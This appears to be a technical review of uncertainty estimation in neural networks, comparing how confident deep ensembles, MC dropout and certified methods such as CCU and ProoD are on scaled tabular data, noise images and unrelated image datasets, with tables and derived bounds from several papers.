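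If ten members chose between two outcomes by tossing coins, they would all agree in only one of 512 cases, so this much agreement is not a coincidence. The members learned from the same patients, which apparently gave them similar slopes for many features. Training each member on a different subset, as in the bootstrapped ensemble, did not prevent the agreement. These results suggest that image ensembles may also agree more on heavily scaled inputs than independent guesses would, although the networks here were much simpler, with a single hidden layer of 30 units for MIMIC-III and 75 for eICU.

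An average AUROC also hides large differences between features. When one feature is scaled in one direction, all patients end up with the same prediction, so the AUROC on the two disagreement scores tends towards either 0% or 100%. An average of 30% could mean that the ensemble detects corruption almost perfectly in three of ten features and misses it entirely in the other seven.

*Trust Issues* and *Know Your Limits* both state that entropy is highest when all the probability is on one class, but it is lowest in that case. If the experiments had contained the same error, entropy and confidence would have given opposite results for the single networks. Ulmer and colleagues report the same trend for both measures, so the error seems to be only in the text.

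### The exceptions

Four methods did not follow the downward trend, and two of them are not classifiers. Probabilistic principal component analysis fits a Gaussian distribution to the records, so a record's log-probability keeps falling with the square of its distance from the mean. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each record, and its reconstruction error measures novelty. Neither score levels off as a softmax probability does.

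The anchored ensemble was the only deep ensemble that did comparatively well. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the penalty keeps its members diverse. Where the data hardly constrain a weight, each member's weight stays near its own random value, so the members are more likely to have different slopes for a feature that matters little on ordinary records. The anchored ensemble was slightly worse at telling patients who died from those who survived, with an AUROC of 83.7% on MIMIC-III and 83.2% on eICU, against 84.7% on both for the ordinary ensemble.

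Bayes-by-Backprop also did comparatively well, but its AUROC for predicting death was only 62.8% and 61.1%. The researchers attribute its apparent caution mostly to underfitting. A model that has learned little about the task tends to give less confident predictions, so this result is only weak evidence in favour of the method.

### Unusual patients without scaling

*Trust Issues* also includes tests in which every value is real. The researchers left a group of patients out of training and checked whether the models were less certain about them, following a design from *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020). The groups included patients with epilepsy, thyroid disorders, kidney failure or planned admissions.

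Nearly all the methods failed here too, including the autoencoder and the Gaussian model. The exception was newborns in MIMIC-III, who differed significantly from the training data in about 70% of their features. The other groups also often differed in many features, but a plot of eICU patients shows planned admissions scattered among the rest. They are much closer to the data than a record with one value multiplied by 10,000.

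When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the MIMIC-III training data, the models were barely better than chance at detecting that these patients differed from the training patients. The AUROC for predicting death in this group was 74% for both the ordinary ensemble and MC dropout, down from about 85% in the general population, so a doctor would have received worse predictions without a useful warning.

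The last test swapped the two hospital collections. A two-dimensional plot showed almost no overlap between them, yet only the autoencoder and the Gaussian model did well in both directions. Dropout and the bootstrapped ensemble improved slightly in one direction but not in the other. Their failure to flag the unfamiliar data would have done little harm here, since both still predicted deaths in the other collection with an AUROC of 87%.

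### Uncertainty plots for two features

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their theorem with synthetic data only. They trained on 500 points from the half-moons dataset, whose two classes are shaped like interlocking crescents. The dataset has only two features, so they could plot uncertainty over a wide area around the data.

The single network had large open regions of constant high confidence, separated by a band of uncertainty along the decision boundary. Averaging several networks made the band wider and less sharp, and anchoring widened it further, but regions of constant certainty remained. Points equally far from the data can therefore have high uncertainty or almost none, depending on whether they lie inside the band.

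The variance between members hardly changed across the plots, except in the anchored ensemble. Mutual information behaved differently from the other scores. It was lowest around the training data, as it should be, but the region of low uncertainty extended well beyond it. An ordinary ensemble reduced this effect, and the anchored ensemble almost removed it.

The mutual information plots have a stated colour range of 4 to 5, but with two classes, mutual information cannot exceed one bit, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used in the table above. The plotted quantity must therefore differ from the definition, perhaps by a constant, so only the shapes in these plots are informative.

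### A 2026 test on regression

*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compared ensembles and MC dropout with neural activation coverage (NAC), which checks whether a network's internal activity resembles its activity on training data. The test used ten tabular datasets and shifted every feature upwards by about four standard deviations. On six datasets, NAC's uncertainty estimates had the strongest correlation with whether a record was shifted. Ensembles or dropout matched or beat NAC on the other four.

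These were regression tasks, in which a network predicts a number instead of a class, so the results don't apply to classification confidence. Without a softmax, the predictions of ReLU networks keep changing linearly far from the data. If two members have different slopes, the gap between their predictions grows with the distance, and so does the standard deviation. In classification, the standard deviation of the predicted probability can never exceed 0.5.

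## How confident are ensembles and dropout on unscaled noise images?

The theorem about scaled inputs doesn't cover noise images whose pixels stay in the valid range, so a network may give them any confidence. Mean confidences on such images range from 29% to 100%, depending on the training set and the kind of noise. The most detailed evidence on deep ensembles comes from one experiment in a paper posted in 2020 and presented at a conference in 2021. The ensemble's mean confidence on noise was close to 100% when it was trained on MNIST, and between 45% and 74% when it was trained on each of three other datasets. Mean confidences for MC dropout on pure noise are hard to find, even in papers from 2025 and 2026.

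### Single networks on smoothed noise

Hein and colleagues tested single networks on smoothed noise, using a small LeNet for MNIST and a ResNet for the other datasets. The mean maximum confidence on noise was 46.3% for MNIST, 72.0% for SVHN, 82.5% for CIFAR-10 and 61.4% for CIFAR-100. These values are far above the ideal of 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100, but below the networks' means on their own test images, which were 99.1%, 98.0%, 94.9% and 75.1% respectively. Because the means on noise are all below 90%, they don't guarantee that any noise image had a confidence above 0.9. Given these means, at most 46% of the noise images could have exceeded 0.9 for MNIST, 78% for SVHN, 91% for CIFAR-10 and 68% for CIFAR-100.

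The networks in this test were already trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. To lower confidence further, Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and used the logarithm of the network's confidence as the loss on those images. The MMC on new noise of the same kind then fell to 10.0% for the three ten-class datasets and 1.0% for CIFAR-100, which equals 1/C in each case. The error on real test images changed by less than one percentage point. A network can therefore have low confidence on noise and still classify well, at least when it was trained on that kind of noise.

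Hein and colleagues did not report an MMC for uniform noise, but they measured how much they had to scale it for confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Unscaled uniform noise was therefore already close to the point where the MNIST network became almost certain, although that network had the lowest confidence of the four on smoothed noise.

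These factors also matter for the earlier result that nearly all the scaled images kept a confidence above 95% after clipping to the valid pixel range. Multiplying uniform noise by 28.1 and then clipping it turns about 96% of the pixels fully white, so a typical image in the SVHN test was almost blank. A factor of 1.5 turns only a third of them white. The result is therefore good evidence about uniform noise for MNIST but not for the colour datasets.

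### A deep ensemble on uniform noise

In the appendix to their paper on infinite features, Kristiadi and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with a single network on unscaled uniform noise. They used LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the other datasets. All values are percentages.

| Training set | MMC on noise, single | MMC on noise, ensemble | MMC on real images, single | MMC on real images, ensemble | FPR@95 on noise, single | FPR@95 on noise, ensemble |
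|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 26.2 | 86.0 |
| SVHN | 68.9 | 48.1 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.4 | 45.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 55.8 | 94.9 |

On MNIST, averaging barely changed the confidence, and the ensemble was more confident on noise than on real digits. Its mean confidence on noise, at least 99.85%, also shows that its separately trained members usually predicted the same digit. The paper doesn't state how many members there were, but suppose there were five, the usual number. If one member predicts a different class from the ensemble, it gives the ensemble's class a probability of at most 0.5, so the averaged confidence on that image is at most 0.9. Given the mean, this can happen on at most 1.5% of the noise images, so all five members must have predicted the same digit on at least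 98.5% of them.

Brightness may be part of the reason. An MNIST image is mostly black, while uniform noise averages half brightness everywhere, so the network receives something like a scaled-up input. But brightness can't explain everything, and the fine grain of the noise probably matters too. Half of the smoothed noise of Hein and colleagues starts as uniform noise and stays about as bright after blurring, yet the MNIST network's mean confidence on that half was at most 83%. That bound follows from the overall mean of 46.3% and the minimum possible confidence of 10% on the other half.

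On SVHN, the ensemble was 20.8 points less confident on noise than the single network, as one would hope from averaging, and far fewer noise images passed the threshold. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ensemble was 9.2 and 15.7 points more confident on noise than the single network, although it was slightly less confident on real images. Most of the noise then passed the threshold, which had rejected about three quarters of it for the single CIFAR-10 network.

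### The same ensembles on unrelated images

The noise results look stranger when compared with the other tests in the same experiment. In those tests, the ensembles received images from KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, and from the collections described earlier.

| Trained on | Tested on | MMC, single | MMC, ensemble | FPR@95, single | FPR@95, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
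| MNIST | EMNIST | 78.1 | 74.1 | 24.5 | 21.4 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 73.1 | 63.1 | 14.3 | 5.6 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 79.8 | 71.7 | 26.8 | 11.3 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | 85.7 | 72.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 62.5 | 59.7 | 29.3 | 37.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 74.5 | 65.6 | 52.7 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 71.4 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
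| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 71.7 | 56.0 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 57.6 | 20.4 | 12.6 |
| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 72.5 | 61.9 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 53.5 | 44.7 | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 50.7 | 47.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 78.3 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 38.9 | 38.1 | 60.8 | 59.6 |

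The ensemble had a lower mean confidence than the single network in all 16 of these tests, by about eight points on average. It was more confident than the single network only on noise for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The ensemble's confidence does not reliably fall as inputs look less like the training data. The MNIST ensemble had a mean confidence of 99.9% on noise, compared with 71.7% on clothing and 72.7% on grey photographs. The CIFAR-10 ensemble was also more confident on noise than on any of the four image collections, including the closely related photographs in CIFAR-100, but the SVHN ensemble was least confident on noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that an MNIST ensemble had low confidence on examples from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, that looked unlike the training digits. That finding does not extend to uniform noise, which also looks nothing like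 a digit.

Noise also explains why the ensemble does worse than the single network on CIFAR-10 in the main text of the infinite-features paper, where Kristiadi and colleagues report an average FPR@95 of 51.0% for the ensemble and 38.9% for the single network. The individual results in the appendix give slightly different averages, 55.1% and 43.0%, but the same 12-point gap. Without noise, the appendix averages are 47.4% for the ensemble and 47.2% for the single network.

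### Were the ensemble's members more confident than the baseline?

An ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the average of its members' mean confidences. The CIFAR-10 members must therefore have averaged at least 73.9% on noise, and the CIFAR-100 members at least 45.1%. The single networks in the comparison had mean confidences of 64.7% and 29.4%. So the ensembles were more confident because their members were, and the members probably exceeded the single networks by more than these gaps, since any disagreement among them would have lowered the ensemble's confidence.

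A difference in training could be responsible. The paper reports training LeNet with Adam and ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent, both for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. It gives no separate recipe for the ensemble and doesn't specify whether the ensemble members had the adversarial training that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered as an option. If they did, or if their weight decay was different, the comparison would mix the effect of averaging with the effect of the training method.

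Chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Uniform noise images differ pixel by pixel but all have the same texture, and ResNet-18 averages its final features over the whole image. It probably computes nearly the same features, and so nearly the same confidence, for every noise image. The MMC on thousands of noise images would then depend mostly on how one trained network responds to that texture, and could vary a great deal between random starts.

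The FPR@95 figures support this. For the CIFAR-100 ensemble, 94.9% of noise images passed the threshold, with a mean confidence of 45.1%. CIFAR-10 photographs had a higher mean, 51.3%, but only 76.9% passed. The confidences on noise must be bunched more closely above the threshold, while those on photographs are spread on both sides of it. The CIFAR-10 ensemble shows the same pattern, with 86.0% of noise images passing at a mean of 73.9%, against 58.0% of CIFAR-100 photographs at a mean of 70.7%.

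If the differences are due to chance, the 20.8-point improvement on SVHN is no more reliable than the worse results on the other two datasets. The appendix gives no error bars for the single network or the ensemble, and those for the other methods come from repeated predictions, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Publishing each ensemble member's MMC on noise would show how much of each difference comes from averaging.

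### How many noise images received near-certain predictions?

The earlier bounds turn each mean into a minimum or maximum share of noise images with confidence above a given level. These shares allow for rounding in the published means, and the maxima are rounded up.

| Training set | Above 0.9, single | Above 0.9, ensemble | Above 0.99, single | Above 0.99, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | at least 99.5% | at least 98.5% | at least 95% | at least 85% |
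| CIFAR-10 | at most 69% | at most 80% | at most 62% | at most 72% |
| SVHN | at most 74% | at most 48% | at most 67% | at most 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | at most 32% | at most 50% | at most 30% | at most 46% |

Only the MNIST figures show that near-certain predictions were common. For the other three datasets, their true share could be zero. For the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ensembles, that share was probably well below the maximum if the confidences on noise are as closely bunched as the FPR@95 suggests.

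The high FPR@95 values do not contradict this, because the thresholds behind them were fairly low. Call the CIFAR-10 ensemble's threshold τ. The 86.0% of noise images above τ contribute at least τ each to the mean, and the other 14.0% contribute at least 0.1 each, so

0.739 ≥ 0.86τ + 0.14 × 0.1, which gives τ ≤ 0.84.

The same calculation for the CIFAR-100 ensemble gives a threshold of at most 0.48.

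For SVHN, the FPR@95 could lower the maximum considerably. Only 3.8% of noise images passed the ensemble's threshold, so if that threshold was 0.9 or lower, at most 3.8% had a confidence above 0.9. The paper doesn't report the threshold.

### Methods that were less confident on noise

The last-layer Laplace approximation had a lower MMC on uniform noise than the ensemble on every dataset: 95.7% for MNIST, 39.1% for CIFAR-10, 41.0% for SVHN and 22.0% for CIFAR-100. Part of the difference is that it is less confident in general, since its MMC on real SVHN images was also 5.4 points below the ensemble's. Even temperature scaling had a lower MMC on noise than the ensemble for CIFAR-10 (54.7%) and CIFAR-100 (25.7%), though it left MNIST at 100.0%.

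Only the extra variance that Kristiadi and colleagues proposed for scaled inputs solved the problem on MNIST. For unscaled images, they applied it to the network's hidden values as well as to the pixels, because an input with ordinary pixel values can still produce unusual hidden values. When they tuned the amount of variance on held-out real images alone, the MMC fell from 95.7% to 15.1% on noise and from 97.4% to 97.0% on real digits. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the same tuning lowered the MMC on noise by less than two points. Tuning on smoothed noise as well lowered it to 32.0% and 27.3%, respectively, but also lowered confidence on real images by 7.5 and 4.4 points.

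### What is known about MC dropout

Neither the inequality for ensembles nor the large comparison above covers dropout, and recent papers that combine dropout with noise measure other things.

The closest experiment to what is needed here is in *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), which compares ten existing methods with a new one and includes uniform noise in the test data for networks trained on CIFAR-100. For MC dropout, they used a small convolutional network that switches off 20% of units and averages ten runs. They scored each image by predictive entropy and evaluated detection with AUROC, FPR@95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, none of which measures how confident dropout was. The ten existing methods include SWAG but no deep ensemble.

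The benchmark also reports inconsistent figures. The noise set is 5,000 images in one place and 10,000 in another, and dropout's calibration error on CIFAR-10 (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is first given as 0.0185 and later as above 0.04. Repeating the benchmark with mean confidence included would be easy because the networks are small.

*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) tested a modified form of dropout on MNIST digits with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100. Accuracy fell from 99.25% to 9.74%, about chance level for ten digits. If the pixels ranged from 0 to 1, as the drop in accuracy suggests, these inputs were closer to scaled noise than to valid images. The paper reports that the method detects them efficiently, but this does not establish how confident it was on them.

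In one example, much milder noise did lower dropout's confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025) added Gaussian noise to a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship and ran the network 100 times with different masks. As the noise grew, the class probabilities became more spread out, and at a standard deviation of 0.07 "truck" overtook "ship". If a classifier's probabilities change gradually, two classes must tie when the top class switches, and confidence at that point is at most 0.5. The example therefore shows how dropout behaves near a decision boundary, whereas a pure noise image may lie far from every boundary.

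There is also evidence that dropout's uncertainty doesn't always grow far from the data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) trained regression models on two-dimensional data with a hole in the middle. A Gaussian process correctly had higher variance inside the hole, but dropout's variance was the same everywhere, even though its errors in the hole were large. A regression result doesn't translate into a confidence on noise images, but it shows that predictions under different dropout masks can vary as little where the network has no training data as where it has some.

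## Can their scores tell noise from real test images?

A classifier that is fairly confident about noise can still filter it out if it is more confident about real images. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, tested this for both an ensemble and dropout. On uniform noise, the ensemble's AUROC was within three points of a single network's on four datasets, but far lower on CIFAR-100. In a harder test, they searched around each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, and the ensemble failed every time. Dropout is hard to judge because its score in these tests was not confidence.

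### A classifier with provably low confidence

The main purpose of the paper was to introduce a new classifier, CCU (certified certain uncertainty). It combines an ordinary network with two density models. One estimates how densely the training images fill the area around an input x, and the other does the same for a huge collection of unrelated photographs. If sₖ(x) is the network's own probability for class k, CCU's probability is

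p(k | x) = [ sₖ(x) · p_in(x) + (1/C) · p_out(x) ] / [ p_in(x) + p_out(x) ].

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and those in p_out are at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in. Narrow Gaussians fall off faster than wide ones, so far from all the data p_in becomes negligible next to p_out. The probability of every class then approaches 1/C, even if the network alone would give one class a probability near 1. For two Gaussians with the same centre and widths σ and 2σ, the ratio p_in/p_out at distance d is proportional to exp(−3d²/8σ²), which is about 400 times smaller at d = 4σ than at the centre.

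Meinke and Hein prove two guarantees. The first gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/C, for any chosen ε. The second limits confidence throughout a region of radius R around an input. They treat every centre in p_in as R closer and every centre in p_out as R farther away, which gives an upper limit on p_in/p_out and therefore on confidence. With ten classes, a confidence limit of 0.11 requires p_out to be at least 89 times p_in. With 100 classes and a limit of 0.011, the factor is 989.

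CCU's guarantee comes with a higher test error than an ordinary network's, 5.8% against 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% against 23.3% on CIFAR-100. CCU also had a confidence below 0.11 on 5.3% of the real CIFAR-10 test images, so it sometimes treats a valid image as unknown.

### How the ensemble and dropout were set up

The ensemble averaged the predictions of five networks and used the confidence of the averaged prediction as its score. All five had adversarial training, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had offered as an option. This probably reduced their accuracy. The ensemble's test error on CIFAR-100 was 27.5%, about four percentage points higher than the single network's, although averaging normally reduces errors. Differences between the ensemble and the single network may therefore come from the training as well as the averaging.

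For dropout, Meinke and Hein ran the network seven times and used the variance of the class probabilities as the score, treating low variance as a sign of a real image. Variance measures how much the runs differ, regardless of their confidence. It is zero if all seven runs give "ship" a probability of 1, but also if they all give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, which is the lowest possible confidence. Dropout can therefore get a poor AUROC either because every run is highly confident on noise or because every run spreads its probability evenly across the classes. The even spread would be the ideal response to noise, but this score would penalise it.

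The dropout network also had a different design, an older convolutional one called VGG. The other methods mostly used LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-18 elsewhere, but the researchers were unsure where to put dropout layers in a ResNet. The dropout network's test error was 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.3% on CIFAR-100, about twice the single network's. The design is probably the reason, because another method that used VGG without averaging over dropout masks had similar errors, 11.7% and 43.8%. The effect of averaging over masks can't be isolated without results for the same VGG network with dropout switched off.

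### Results on random noise

The table gives the AUROC in percent. The smoothed noise comes from shuffled and blurred test images.

| Training set | Noise | Single network | MC dropout (variance) | Deep ensemble | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform | 95.2 | 87.9 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Smoothed | 100.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Uniform | 96.9 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
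| Fashion-MNIST | Smoothed | 97.3 | 94.0 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | Uniform | 96.8 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | Smoothed | 96.4 | 93.1 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 96.8 | 81.0 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed | 96.5 | 79.9 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform | 93.3 | 62.0 | 36.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed | 73.4 | 58.7 | 67.5 | 94.6 |

The ensemble beat the single network by at most 2.7 points, and on smoothed noise it scored about six points lower than the single network for both CIFAR datasets. Dropout scored below the single network in all ten rows. Meinke and Hein took this as confirmation that dropout is not useful for detecting OOD inputs. The results support that conclusion for the variance score with these networks, but they provide little evidence about dropout's confidence on noise.

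The AUROC of 36.6% means that the CIFAR-100 ensemble was more confident about the noise than about the real image in 63.4% of random pairs. If all noise images get nearly the same confidence v, as seemed likely in the previous section, then 36.6% of the real images have a confidence above v, and the mean confidence on real images is at most 0.634v + 0.366. If that mean was close to the ensemble's accuracy of 72.5%, its confidence on noise was at least roughly 0.57, far above the ideal of 0.01.

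Averaging may not be the reason for such a low score, because evidential deep learning, which uses a single network and replaces its softmax layer, had an AUROC of only 29.8% on the same noise. The comparison also favours CCU, which trained on unrelated photographs while the ensemble did not.

### Two conflicting sets of results

Kristiadi and colleagues' paper on infinite features also reports the AUROC on uniform noise for single networks and ensembles. Its results closely match the other paper's for three of the single networks but differ for almost everything else.

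| Training set | Single, Meinke and Hein | Single, Kristiadi and colleagues | Ensemble, Meinke and Hein | Ensemble, Kristiadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.2 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 42.6 |
| SVHN | 96.8 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 36.6 | 86.4 |

The largest conflict is over MNIST, where the ensemble of Kristiadi and colleagues had an FPR@95 of 100%. The difference in measures can't explain this conflict. An FPR@95 of 100% means that every noise image passes the threshold that 95% of real images pass. The other 5% of real images rank below all the noise, so the AUROC can't exceed 95%, and the same ensemble couldn't have an AUROC of 97.9%.

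Adversarial training can't be the main cause either, because the single networks were trained without it and their results differ even more. Both papers describe training LeNet on MNIST with almost the same settings, including the learning rate and weight decay. Meinke and Hein also shifted the training digits by random cropping, which the other paper does not mention. The two LeNets may also differ slightly, since researchers use the name for several small convolutional networks.

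The two papers probably used the same noise range. Meinke and Hein drew pixels from 0 to 1. Kristiadi and colleagues state this range only for their scaled noise, but the single networks for the three colour datasets had almost identical scores in both papers. The MNIST networks' scores also differed on inputs without noise. On images of clothing, the single network's AUROC was 97.4% in the earlier paper and 92.2% in the later one. On handwritten letters, it was 89.2% and 95.0%.

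The most plausible explanation is therefore that the papers tested different MNIST networks, and that the confidence of such networks on uniform noise varies a lot. This fits the earlier result that the MNIST network of Hein and colleagues became almost certain when uniform noise was made slightly brighter. A slightly different network might be almost certain without the brightening. Running both networks on the same noise images would settle the question.

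Until someone does this, the near-certainty on MNIST noise in the previous section is a result about one set of trained networks and may not hold for other MNIST ensembles. The other ensemble may still have been highly confident on noise, despite its AUROC of 97.9%. In Kristiadi and colleagues' results, the MNIST ensemble's mean confidence on noise was only about 0.1 points below the single network's, yet its AUROC was 42.5 points higher. Many real digits evidently have a confidence above 99.9%, so even a small drop in confidence on the noise is enough to rank them above it.

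For the colour datasets, the two papers probably used the same trained single networks, in which case their close agreement is not independent confirmation. The papers share twelve tests of these networks, nine on unrelated photographs and three on uniform noise, and the AUROC never differs by more than 0.1 points. Separately trained networks are unlikely to match this closely, and Matthias Hein co-wrote both papers.

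This affects the result on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble did worse than the single network in both papers. The later paper's ensemble had a test error of 20.5%, seven points lower than the earlier one's, so the two were certainly different, and their members are unlikely to have had the same adversarial training. But both ensembles were probably compared with the same single network, which may happen to handle uniform noise unusually well. A fair comparison would need the AUROC of several single networks trained from different random starts, which neither paper reports. Ray and Srivastava's 2026 benchmark doesn't provide this comparison either, because it has no deep ensemble.

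### Searching for the most confident image near noise

Random noise images are a small sample of the inputs that belong to no class, so Meinke and Hein also looked for the worst case. For each dataset, they drew 200 uniform noise images and calculated the largest region around each one in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1/C. For each method, they then ran an automated search that adjusted the pixels, looking for the valid image in that region with the highest confidence or, for dropout, the lowest variance.

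These regions are large. The distance that defines them gives little weight to changes that are common among real images, so a region can contain images that look quite different from the original noise. Meinke and Hein checked that none of the regions contained a training or test image.

The first three numeric columns show how often the search found an image that passed the median score of real test images. For dropout, passing means having a variance below the median. The last three columns give the AUROC for separating real images from those the search found. All values are percentages.

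| Training set | Past the median, single | Past the median, dropout | Past the median, ensemble | AUROC, single | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 72.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | 100.0 | 73.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 90.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 0.2 |

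For the ensemble, the search succeeded on all 1,000 noise images. The paper doesn't give the confidences it reached, but the AUROC is a good indication. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it is printed as 0.0, which means less than 0.05%, so the ensemble's confidence on an image from the search was, on average, at least as high as on 99.95% of the real test images. A trained ensemble is normally almost certain about its clearest real images, so its confidence on the images from the search must also have been close to one. Disagreement between the five members therefore did not protect the ensemble, because the search found images on which they all agreed.

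This does not show how often high confidence occurs without a search. The CIFAR-10 ensemble had an AUROC of 96.6% on random uniform noise and 0.0% after the search. Most noise images therefore get less confidence than real ones, but the same regions also contain much more confident images. The outlier-exposure network in the same comparison had an AUROC of at least 97.6% on uniform noise for every dataset, yet the search passed the median every time.

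Dropout looks more robust in this table, especially on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. This may be partly because its score changes with each set of random masks, which makes a search harder. Low variance can occur at any confidence level, so the 72.5% to 100% in the table are not rates of high confidence. The search may have found images on which all seven runs gave equally uncertain predictions.

CCU had a success rate of 0% and an AUROC of 100% on all five datasets. The choice of regions almost guaranteed this success rate, because CCU's proof rules out high confidence there. The test is more informative about the other methods, and searching regions chosen without reference to CCU would rank the methods more fairly.

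### Later work on guarantees

CCU's guarantee is of little use for images that resemble the training data, because its Gaussians describe photographs too crudely. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) proposed a guarantee for small regions around unrelated photographs. Their method, GOOD, calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence over all images that differ from a given one by at most a fixed amount per pixel. It finds this limit by calculating the possible range of each hidden value, layer by layer, and trains the network to lower it. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on a picture of a chimpanzee was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The two baselines that motivate the method, outlier exposure and the similar training of Hein and colleagues, both use single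 networks.

GOOD restricts the network's design and lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10. To avoid this, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, left the classifier unrestricted and added a small second network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input belongs to the classification task. Their method, ProoD, uses

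p(k | x) = q(x) · sₖ(x) + (1 − q(x))/C.

Its confidence is at most 1/C + (1 − 1/C)q(x), so an upper bound on q also bounds the confidence. The last layer of the second network has only negative weights, so as the input is scaled up in almost any direction, q falls towards zero and the confidence approaches 1/C.

The main comparison in this paper doesn't include an ensemble, dropout or CCU. It leaves out CCU because earlier tests had shown no advantage over outlier exposure except on inputs very far from the data, such as uniform noise. The single-network results are still useful here. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 98.0% on smoothed noise, but only 0.7% when a search could change each pixel by at most 0.01. Such changes are hardly visible, so the single network fails near noise even without the large regions used in the CCU test. An ensemble might resist better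 in such a small region, because one slight change would have to raise confidence in the same class in all five networks.

On this noise, ProoD guarantees an AUROC of at least 38.2% for CIFAR-10 and 9.0% for CIFAR-100 under the same changes. Both are below chance, but methods without a certificate guarantee nothing above zero.

The paper also shows how much scores on smoothed noise can vary between experiments. Its ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 73.4% in the CCU paper. Meinke and colleagues blurred uniform noise instead of shuffled photographs, which may explain part of the gap. The 13-point gap is more than twice the difference between the ensemble and the single network on smoothed noise for CIFAR-100, so that difference is weak evidence that averaging made separation worse.

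## How confident are they on unrelated datasets?

On images from unrelated datasets, deep ensembles are usually less confident than single networks. MC dropout has a smaller effect, and in some tests it still gives near-certain predictions. It is harder to tell how often either method is nearly certain, because the two best-known studies, from 2017 and 2019, present their results mostly as charts. In a 2018 paper, an ensemble trained on pictures of clothing had a confidence of at least 0.9 on about one in nine unrelated photographs. In a 2026 rerun of one of the 2019 tests, ensembles were again more uncertain than single networks, but the results are compatible with a mean confidence anywhere from 40% to 83%.

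### The 2017 experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and tested it on the letters of NotMNIST. Their dropout version switched off 10% of units after each layer. They varied the number of ensemble members and dropout runs, then plotted histograms of predictive entropy.

Both methods had low entropy on digits, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with each added member than dropout's did with each added run, and slightly faster still with adversarial training. Dropout's entropy histogram kept a peak near zero, so its predictions for some letters were almost certain.

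Some high confidence on NotMNIST is understandable. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like a handwritten 1. For a network trained only on digits, 1 is a reasonable label for an I, so NotMNIST is not a purely "far" dataset.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on house numbers (SVHN) and tested it on objects and animals (CIFAR-10). Again, dropout was overconfident and the ensemble was more uncertain. Averaging also lowered the mean confidence on this pair of datasets in the later infinite-features paper.

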